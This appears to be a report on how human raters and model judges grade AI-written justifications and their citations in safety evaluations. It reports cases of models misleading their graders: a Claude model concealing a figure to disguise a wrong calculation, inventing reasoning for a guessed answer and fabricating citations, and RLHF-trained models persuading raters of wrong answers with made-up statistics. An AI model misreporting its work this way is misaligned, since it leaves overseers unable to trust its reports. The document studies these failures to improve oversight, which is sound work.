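# Grading long model-written justifications and their citations in safety evaluations

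## What is graded, and where it occurs in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and outside specialists run to find out whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, or could do harm through its own actions. Many of these tests produce a number, such as the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. In others, a model writes prose, such as a long answer to a question about a hazard, an explanation of why another model's behaviour was acceptable, or a report with references to show that some system is safe. A text like this, which gives reasons and usually sources for a conclusion, is called a justification. A rater is a person who decides whether the reasons hold and whether the sources contain what the model attributes to them. A model that does this work is called a model judge.

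Much of the experimental evidence on how well people and models do this grading comes from fact-checking, research reports and scientific writing. Applying it to safety evaluations requires an inference, because the subject matter, the raters and the consequences of a mistake can all differ.

### Three kinds of text

Tests of dangerous capabilities produce long answers to questions about hazards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such test of two models with downloadable weights. OpenAI asked the models long-form questions about biological threats, covering five stages from the first idea to release, and graded the answers for accuracy. It designed the questions and detailed rubrics (written criteria for giving credit) with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The grading model was a version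 of o1-preview without safety mitigations. OpenAI checked how well this grader agreed with a trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's comments.

The check is better than none, but it is hard to judge how much it shows because OpenAI gives no figure for the agreement. OpenAI mentions one expert, so nobody can tell whether a second would have graded the same way. If the grader was tuned and tested on the same answers, the agreement would also look better than it would on new ones.

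*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting evaluations of this type. Where humans grade, its summary checklist covers who the graders were, how they worked and how much they agreed. Where a model grades, it covers the base model and any changes to it, the grading process, and whether anyone compared the grader with humans or other automatic graders. OpenAI names its grading model and mentions a comparison, but knowing only that a comparison took place gives a reader very little information about how often the model and the expert disagreed.

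Tests of how a model behaves, rather than what it knows, produce a different kind of text, in which a model judge gives its reasons for a safety verdict. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for such tests. An auditor model plays out a scenario with the model under test, for example by posing as a hospital administrator and placing a revealing memo among the patient files. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on dimensions such as deception of the user or self-preservation. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 14 models through 111 scenarios with five different auditors, producing 7,770 transcripts, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Five judges scored each transcript. People could not have read all of this, and in practice they filter by the judge's scores and look at the most interesting cases.

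Petri's judge first quotes the important moments of the transcript, then uses those quotations to write a summary and a justification. According to Anthropic, the judge invents far fewer transcript details when it has to quote first, though this is an impression from use and Anthropic gives no counts. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension and a written justification that cites specific messages. The viewer links the explanations to those messages. Petri is also used outside Anthropic, which built it. *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the second version, mentions recent work from the UK AI Security Institute among the research that had adopted the tool.

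The remaining kind is the cited report offered as evidence for a safety claim. Engineers in older safety-critical industries write assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Researchers have begun to generate assurance cases with language models and, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), to work towards reviewing them automatically. Regulators are also interested, and *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap on the automatic generation of certification documents. Graydon and Lehman set out to determine whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for these uses.

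A close case in the evaluation of AI models themselves is the model-written review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal chat channels and a near-final draft of the card's section on alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft with the channels and write a short opinion fit to publish. Mythos 5 called the section honest, found no claim that misrepresented the internal findings it had checked, and named two main shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and it understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later retracted. Anthropic printed the review as experimental "additional assurance" and revised the draft in response.

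The review is limited as evidence for outsiders because it rests on records that nobody outside the company can open and contains no formal citations. Agreement between reviews is also not always independent evidence. For the earlier card on Claude Opus 4.8, the reviewing model found its own review of the previous model's card and produced a very similar one, so Anthropic told it to stay away from past reviews.

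### Three questions for the grader

A grader of a justification has to check whether the conclusion is right, whether the reasons lead to it, and whether the sources back the reasons. A justification can fail any one of these checks and pass the other two.

Suppose a model concludes that a chatbot's advice to store a solvent at room temperature is safe, because a cited guideline permits it. The guideline exists and does permit it, and the inference is valid, but the guideline is mistaken and the advice is dangerous. A grader who checked only the logic and the citations would pass the whole text.

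Suppose a judge correctly concludes that a model refused a harmful request, and as evidence quotes two passages in which the model was polite. The quotations are exact, but they don't support the verdict, because a model can be polite without refusing.

Anthropic describes real failures of this sort in the Opus 5 card. In one, the model was answering a multiple-choice question about net working capital (roughly, short-term assets minus short-term debts). In its private reasoning, it subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and got 3,300, which was not among the options. It then guessed at the answer key, chose the option of about $3,600, and decided to leave out total current liabilities because that figure would have exposed the mismatch. The final answer presented the subtraction as if it gave 3,600. Anthropic saw misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.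 The case is still useful to graders because the model left out the number they would have needed to catch the error.

Another case comes from Anthropic's review of the model's behaviour during training. The model was given a puzzle about folding a cube and guessed "B" in its private reasoning because the puzzle looked familiar. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, though it had not done this analysis. If such a guess is right, a grader with only an answer key would not detect the invented justification.

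Documents that companies publish under their own names can also give reasons that don't fully support their conclusions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, grants that the card is thorough and that nothing in the critique shows the model to be unsafe. But it argues that some of the card's reassuring verdicts rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt. This is one reader's argument, and Anthropic might well contest it. Because it concerns only whether the reasons support the conclusions, someone could accept it and still believe every number and verdict in the card.

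A citation can also be wrong when the claims and conclusion are right. A model may correctly state that two medicines interact, correctly conclude that a patient should not take both, and cite an article that does not exist. During the training of Opus 5, Anthropic observed the model inventing file contents, program output, and citations for work it had not done.

The hardest question varies with the text. With a Petri transcript, checking the sources is easy, because the rater has the whole transcript and can follow a link to each quoted message. It is harder to judge whether the quoted messages justify the score. Anthropic noticed that its judges occasionally marked a transcript as "misaligned behavior" when the rubric explicitly excluded the case, apparently because something else in the transcript deserved attention. Adding separate dimensions for such things sometimes helped. The justification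 for a wrong score like this could still quote every message accurately. In a long cited report, opening the sources may be most of the work.

### Claims, citations and citation faults

Graders break a justification into claims. A claim is a statement that a rater can judge true or false, or supported or unsupported, on its own. "The medicine is suitable for children and the dose is correct" contains two claims, because one could be true and the other false. A claim is decisive if the conclusion does not follow without it.

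A citation is a reference, link or quoted passage that a model attaches to a claim. The source is the document the citation points to. The distinction matters because several citations can point to the same source, and an accurate citation can point to a source that does not help support the claim.

Citations go wrong in three ways. A fabricated citation points to a source that does not exist. A citation with wrong details points to a real source but has an error in the author, title, year, venue or link. A misattributed citation points to a real source that does not contain what the claim attributes to it. The last two errors can occur together, but their consequences differ. A wrong year makes the source harder for the rater to find, but the source may still fully support the claim. A misattributed citation can have every bibliographic detail right, so checking that the source exists will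 not reveal the error.

The same terms apply to a model judge's quotations. If a judge attributes words to a transcript that does not contain them, the citation is misattributed rather than fabricated, because the transcript itself exists.

A source gives full support when it backs every part of a claim and partial support when it backs only some of it. A source is relevant if it is on the same subject as the claim, whether or not it supports the claim.

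### How graders' agreement is measured

Studies of grading usually report how closely two graders agree, or how closely one grader agrees with a reference label, which is the answer the researchers treat as correct. Three statistics are common in these studies.

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. It is easy to interpret but can mislead when one label dominates, because two people who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully.

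Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. If two graders each call 90 of 100 replies "safe" and agree on 92 of the 100, chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

For numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, the intraclass correlation estimates the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or from noise. A value near 1 means that raters give each text almost the same score, and a value near 0 means that the scores depend mostly on the rater or on noise.

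All three describe consistency. Two raters who share the same misunderstanding will agree very well.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a child of a certain weight, and the chatbot recommends a dose. A second model judges the reply "safe" and gives ten claims and ten citations in support. Letters stand in for the names of the sources.

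| Claim | Content | Citations | What a full check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The medicine is meant for fever in children | A | A supports the claim |
| 2 | The right dose depends on the child's weight | B | B supports the claim |
| 3 | Doses need a minimum interval between them | C | C supports the claim |
| 4 | There is a maximum amount per day | D | D supports the claim |
| 5 (decisive) | The recommended dose is within the limit for this child's weight | E | E is on topic but does not support the claim |
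| 6 | Side effects are uncommon at normal doses | F | F does not exist |
| 7 | An oral syringe measures the liquid better than a kitchen spoon | G, H | G supports the claim, H does not |
| 8 | Parents should not combine products with the same ingredient | I, J | Both support the claim, but the citation to J has the wrong year |
| 9 | A fever does not always need medicine | none | No source to check |
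| 10 | Some symptoms alongside a fever call for a doctor | none | No source to check |

The verdict depends on claim 5, because everything else in the list could be true of a reply that recommended a dangerous dose. Source E is relevant because it discusses fever medicine for children, but it gives no limits by weight, so the citation to it is misattributed. The citation to H is also misattributed. The citation to F is fabricated, and the one to J has wrong details, though the source fully supports the claim.

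Claims 9 and 10 have no citations, so they contain no citation faults. A rater would notice the missing citations only by going through the claims one by one, rather than the list of references.

The chatbot's reply may still be safe. Perhaps the dose was right and a pharmacist could quickly confirm it, but the justification gives no good reason to think so. How much that should count compared with a wrong year at claim 8 depends on the scoring rule.

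## Why raters accept wrong justifications

The justification for the fever medicine looks sound until someone opens source E. The rater then has to search it for a dose limit by weight, and because the limit isn't there, has to read everything relevant to confirm that it's missing. A long justification can contain dozens of such claims, and even a light check takes time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants answered yes-or-no questions with access to a model's answer and links to sources. They spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question if they opened a source and 1.08 minutes if they didn't.

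A rater who doesn't check a justification has to judge it by what is visible in the text, mainly how fluent, confident and long it is and whether it has references. Kim and colleagues review psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and found some explanations with very little content convincing. Superficial cues had more influence when people had little time or knew little about the subject.

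These habits make some sense with human authors, because someone who writes clearly and supplies twenty references has probably spent time on the subject. A language model can produce equally clear prose and as many references for a wrong conclusion almost as easily as for a right one, so these cues lose much of their value.

Readers are also tempted to assume that a reference would pass a check, simply because they could check it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. The participants trusted its answers more because of the citations, but felt no need to check them. In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates on references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. Users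 were highly satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

### Wrong answers under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes wrong answers harder to catch. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve answers that merely look right, the training can favour such answers.

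One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, far too little time to read it all. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a set of coding problems, and could write tests and run the program. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

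Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for question answering. The task-specific one imitated human judgements of arguments for answers, and the general one imitated users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rater errors before RLHF | Rater errors after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
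|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The acceptance rates cover only the items that both versions of the model got wrong. Guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so raters did worse than chance after the model's task-specific training. Their approval of the outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models barely improved at the tasks. Raters used the full three minutes with both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness is not a good explanation.

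The raters' comments and the model's outputs suggest why raters accepted wrong answers. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and raters noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and a rater gave them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every one of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

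Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since disputed how the models came to behave this way. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code and found that the training process cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness.

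They reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters often can't read everything either. That is true of many raters, but the paper presented its setup as standard training and did not mention the missing text.

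The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. It casts much less doubt on the measurements of the raters, who had the passage and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. That finding matters more for grading, whatever produced the persuasive text. The percentages were measured on two small models, now old, under very short time limits.

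A later study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), also found that a model's reasons can hide its errors. Participants checked data that a model had extracted from documents. Model-written explanations made them faster but less likely to detect errors, and preliminary evidence suggested that the problem was worse for complex answers.

### Do citations raise trust even when they are random?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of citations. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages, found by searching for the text of the answer, or random ones taken from other participants' questions.

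Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Yet some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said that more sources were always better, or that an answer should have at least ten good ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random. In their regression, adjusted for demographic differences, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. The gain from random citations over none was therefore small, about 0.13 points, and they report no separate test of it. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

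*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment (one whose analysis the researchers fixed in advance) with 4,927 people in the United States. References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one changed trust by −0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each task, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad links. One bad link among several is easier to miss than an entirely random list, which may be why Ding's participants reacted and Li and Aral's did not. The estimate for irrelevant links is imprecise because it comes from only two questions.

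Of the types of explanation Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested in *Trust Me on This*, attributing an answer to sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective. Most justifications in safety evaluations make factual or technical claims, so references may be especially likely to increase raters' trust in them.

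### Did checking lower trust, or did doubters check?

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%), and they gave those answers lower trust ratings.

The researchers favour the explanation that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. Alternatively, people may have lowered their rating after checking and seeing an address with no connection to the question. Both could be true. The experiment can't distinguish between them because participants chose whether to check, and nobody recorded their trust beforehand. A cleaner test would randomly assign some people to check.

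The study also found that participants' trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall after they checked a random citation. This is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of checking, though a person might well rate one answer lower without trusting the next one less.

Kim's data give some support to both explanations. Participants who clicked on a source rated the model's justification lower than those who didn't, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when the answer was right (5.04 against 5.29) and by 0.79 when it was wrong (4.08 against 4.87). Reading the sources probably lowered some ratings, because prior doubt alone doesn't obviously explain why the gap is three times as wide for wrong answers. The smaller gap for right answers looks more like the result of prior doubt. But participants chose whether to click in both cases, and Kim and colleagues leave the direction of causation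 open.

### Trust and accurate reliance

Unlike Ding and colleagues, Kim and colleagues also measured whether people ended up with the right answer. In their preregistered experiment, 308 participants in the United States each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three sources. The percentages below are the shares of participants who submitted the same answer as Theta.

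| What accompanied the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often agreed with wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the effects of adding explanations or sources are more useful than the overall rates of agreement. An explanation alone raised agreement by 11.0 points when the answer was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Sources alone raised agreement by 6.2 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 10.0 points when it was wrong.

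The last row is the closest to what someone grading a justification sees, and it shows almost no protection. Agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, only 1.3 points below the rate for a bare answer.

Ding's finding that citations raise trust is compatible with Kim's finding that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. Trust is how much confidence someone has in an answer, while accurate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. In Kim's study, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7 and their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. But fewer of them accepted the wrong answer. Sources can impress most readers and still help a minority reject a wrong answer.

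Source quality also differed. Kim's sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the truth. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless sources might not help and could even make a wrong answer look better.

Participants often answered incorrectly even after opening a good source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click.

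Participants also missed faults they could have found without checking a source. In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, one statement contradicted another. One of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Contradictions like this reduced agreement with the wrong answers from 83.3% to 69.7%, but most participants still accepted an answer that the explanation refuted.

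### From ordinary users to paid raters

None of these experiments used justifications from safety evaluations. Most participants were ordinary users with no instructions to check the sources, so the results may not apply to paid raters who have instructions.

The checking rates are the least likely to carry over to professional raters. Kim and colleagues also ran a study in which 16 people talked through their reasoning while using ChatGPT. Those participants clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, so being observed may not explain the whole gap, but the rate clearly depends on the setting. A rater whose instructions require opening every source should check far more than a casual user. Trust scores don't transfer well either, because a gain of 0.39 points on a slider doesn't show how many wrong justifications a professional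 would pass.

Raters are probably drawn to fluent, consistent arguments too, at least when time is short. Wen and colleagues screened their raters and gave them practice examples and a financial incentive to be right, but the raters still accepted many wrong answers. However, they gave only one overall verdict on each output. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether more detailed feedback would be more robust, and raters who judge each claim separately may be harder to mislead.

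Expertise might help, but it doesn't guarantee that raters will open the sources. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust more among people with less education and among those who did not work in technology, which suggests that specialists would be less impressed. But the peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) are specialists whose job is to find faults in papers, and checking citations was only a small part of their usual procedure. They wanted to check the citations critical to a paper's framing themselves, and suggested leaving the less important ones to AI. The equivalent in a safety evaluation would be to make raters open the sources for the decisive claims first, before they run out of time.

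## Dividing a justification into claims and steps

A rater can't check the sources for the decisive claims first without knowing which claims those are, and continuous prose rarely makes that obvious. Fact-checkers deal with long texts by rewriting them as lists of claims and checking each claim separately. A rater grading a justification also has to record which claims the conclusion depends on, because the claims can all be true and still not support the conclusion.

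### From a sentence to a list

Claim 5 in the fever-medicine example was that the recommended dose is within the limit for the child's weight. A model would more likely have written a longer sentence, such as this invented one:

> The medicine also comes as a liquid, and since the guideline allows up to 300 mg per dose for a child of this weight with no liver disease, the recommended 250 mg is safe (E).

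The rater first splits the sentence into claims, then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Here, that means replacing "this weight" with "20 kg". The rater then attaches the citations, marks the decisive claims and records what each claim depends on.

| | Claim | Citation | Decisive? | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The medicine comes as a liquid | Unclear, possibly E | No | – |
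| b | The guideline allows a 20 kg child with no liver disease up to 300 mg of the medicine per dose | E | Yes | – |
| c | The chatbot recommended 250 mg of the medicine per dose | None, but the rater can read the reply | Yes | – |
| d | The recommended dose is within the guideline's limit for this child | None, because it is an inference | Yes | b, c |
| Conclusion | The recommended dose is safe for this child | – | – | d |

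If b is unsupported, d and the conclusion lose their support too, but if a is wrong, nothing else changes. A rater who deletes claims one at a time to see whether the conclusion still follows will miss the importance of two claims that each support it independently. The conclusion still follows if either claim is deleted, but it fails if both are wrong, so the rater should mark them as decisive together.

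Software can do much of the splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, which uses a language model to process an answer sentence by sentence. The model removes opinions and other unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguous wording, such as "next year" without a date. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify discards the sentence. Otherwise, the model rewrites it as separate claims and puts any context it inferred in brackets. A fact-checker can discard unclear sentences to avoid checking a guess, but a rater should keep them and mark them as unclear, because an argument hasn't established its conclusion if a claim it depends on is ambiguous.

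Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether extracted claims followed from the original text and covered everything checkable in it. With VeriScore, an earlier method, 99.2% of the claims followed from the text, but they covered only 56.1% of the checkable information. With Claimify, the corresponding figures were 99.0% and 87.6%. A rater who saw only VeriScore's list would find almost nothing wrong with it but would miss much of the answer, so somebody has to compare the list with the text before grading starts. The researchers developed Claimify themselves and tested it with one model and one set of 396 chatbot answers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

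Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether claims could stand alone. In one of their examples, a sentence says that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is easy to understand but omits the podcast's topic, so a checker might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and wrongly mark the claim false. They therefore checked each claim with and without the missing context and compared the verdicts. When the evidence came from Google, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims.

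It is also unclear where splitting should stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". A practical rule is to stop when a claim's remaining parts would all be true or all be false. Finer splitting doesn't reliably improve the checking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed because the gains in accuracy come with added noise.

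### Lost qualifiers and unclear citations

A rater can easily lose a qualifier when splitting a sentence. If the rater shortened claim b to "the guideline allows a 20 kg child up to 300 mg per dose", the condition about liver disease would disappear. The shorter claim might then pass without anyone checking whether this child has liver disease.

Keeping every qualifier inside the claim causes a different problem, because one wrong qualifier makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. One existing system extracts "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a claim and lists the year and the exclusion separately. Another keeps everything in a single claim. TriQua stores the population as the core of the claim and attaches the year and the exclusion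 as qualifiers, and its checker can mark each of them wrong separately.

TriQua's scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT differed from those based on human judgements by an average of 0.082 on a 0-to-1 scale. With the same underlying model, the other two systems differed by 0.085 and 0.090. The improvement is small, but a rater can use the same layout in a spreadsheet at no cost.

Connecting words matter too. If "since" is dropped from the fever-medicine sentence, the list of claims no longer shows that the model offered the guideline as its reason. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a prompt that has the splitting model identify how the parts of a sentence relate before dividing it.

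Attaching a citation to claims is harder when it stands at the end of a paragraph, because it might support the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions. Their main analysis counted a citation as covering only the nearest claim sentence before it. By this rule, 49.6% of the claims from GPT-4.1 mini had a citation. The figure is low partly because of the rule, since that model tended to put its citations at the end of the answer.

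*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) is more lenient and accepts support from sources cited within a set number of sentences before or after the claim. If a paragraph has four claims and one citation at the end, Zhang's rule would leave three claims uncited. With a window of three sentences, all four would count if the source supports them.

Either rule can be unfair to a particular text. It seems better for a human rater to record the doubt, much as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does for research reports. It distinguishes sentences with their own citation from those supported elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier one. A specific claim, such as a percentage, counts as having no known source unless a nearby citation clearly covers it. The people running the evaluation should choose a rule before grading, or two raters could reach different results even if they agree about every source.

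### True claims that mislead together

A list of claims can also be misleading even when each claim is accurate. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. They had a language model split each summary into events, then shuffled the events and had the model write them up in the new order. In one example, Mike's violence leads to a break-up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

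The researchers then measured how well automatic evaluators could tell accurate summaries from misleading ones, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 50.45% when it checked the facts one by one and 64.23% when it judged the whole summary, the best result among existing methods. These are small, older models, and a current one would probably do better at judging the whole summary. It wouldn't necessarily do better at checking separate facts, because each of those facts is true.

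Raters can deal with this by writing down what the text implies and treating it as another claim to check, such as "The outing provoked the violence." They should also reread the whole justification after grading its parts, since they may miss the implication when reading the claims as a list.

### What is gained by rating the parts

Splitting a text takes time, so it is worth doing only if it produces better ratings than scoring the whole text after one reading. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on 120 long summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and the rest by models that are now obsolete. Three raters either scored a summary as a whole or judged whether the original document supported each clause. The researchers averaged the clause ratings to score the summary. The table gives the average standard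 deviation between raters on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Summaries | Whole text | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this difference probably arises because averaging many yes-or-no answers cancels out some of the noise. For the stories, the whole-text scores also came from an earlier project with its own raters. Still, a more consistent score makes real differences between models easier to detect, and clause ratings show where the errors are.

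Krishna and colleagues also used the existing ratings to simulate having raters judge only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full ratings did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89. If there are no ties, this means that about 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30–40%. For the biomedical summaries, rating 30% of the clauses or fewer gave worse agreement than rating the whole text.

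The researchers studied summaries with many errors, and they warn that rating only some of the claims may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. A good modern justification may have only one serious error, and a rater who skips half the claims has a 50% chance of skipping it.

Raters still have to read the source when they rate clause by clause. In a separate test, raters judged clauses with and without planted errors. They were right 93% of the time without help and 92% when the relevant passages were highlighted. Almost all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source document.

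The closest study to a replication is *CQA-Eval* (2025), by Bologna, Pan and colleagues. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, three per answer. The answers came from doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The physicians judged either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences individually. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which resembles Cohen's kappa but assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. The two sentence-level figures in each row come from different ways of combining the ratings.

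| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

The gain for correctness is consistent with Krishna's result. Some of the gain may come from easy cases, because the physicians rated nearly all the sentences correct and Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for one label being so common. Relevance is harder to judge from a single sentence, so it makes sense to rate it for the whole answer.

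Sentence-level rating also seemed to reduce a bias towards longer answers. Doctors wrote the shortest answers, which scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole but 0.99 when rated by sentence. Rating by sentence took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds an answer compared with 239, though rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results.

These answers averaged only 106 to 170 tokens, and both models are old. There still seems to be no comparison of this kind for the multi-page reports that current models write. The case for splitting those reports rests on two studies that agree about factual accuracy, and on the practical need to know which sources to open.

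### Grading the reasoning

Once the claims are listed, the rater can grade the inferences between them. For each inference, the rater assumes the premises are true and asks whether the conclusion follows. It helps to try to imagine a case in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false.

In the fever-medicine table, d is supposed to follow from b and c. But b applies only to children without liver disease, and nobody has said whether this child has it. The rater should add "this child has no liver disease" as a missing premise and look for it in the conversation. If it isn't there, the inference fails, even if the guideline allows exactly what the model claims. The step from d to the conclusion also has a gap, because a single dose within the limit can be unsafe if the parent repeats it too soon or also gives the child another product with the same ingredient.

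Raters can separate false premises from bad inferences by assuming the premises are true when they check the reasoning. Otherwise, a rater who already agrees with the conclusion may overlook a bad inference, and one who knows that a premise is false may not check the reasoning. If the rater records separate verdicts on the premises and the reasoning, someone else can see whether the justification needs a better source or a better argument.

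Software can check some steps without human judgement, for example by recomputing a sum. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that uses formal logic to check financial claims against filed accounts. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

The rater also has to look for evidence that the model left out. The rater can ask what fact would change the conclusion, then check where it would appear, such as elsewhere in the cited source or in the transcript. In the working-capital answer from Anthropic's Opus 5 card, the model left out the figure that would have exposed the error. Splitting the text into claims can't reveal such omissions, and the low agreement on risks in Bologna's study suggests that people find them hard to judge. Bologna and colleagues propose trying risk checklists. For safety evaluations, a domain expert could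 list the expected evidence before anyone reads the justification.

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that soundness isn't enough for fact-checking, because a reader can infer more from a true statement than the evidence supports. This is another reason to look for omissions even when every step is valid.

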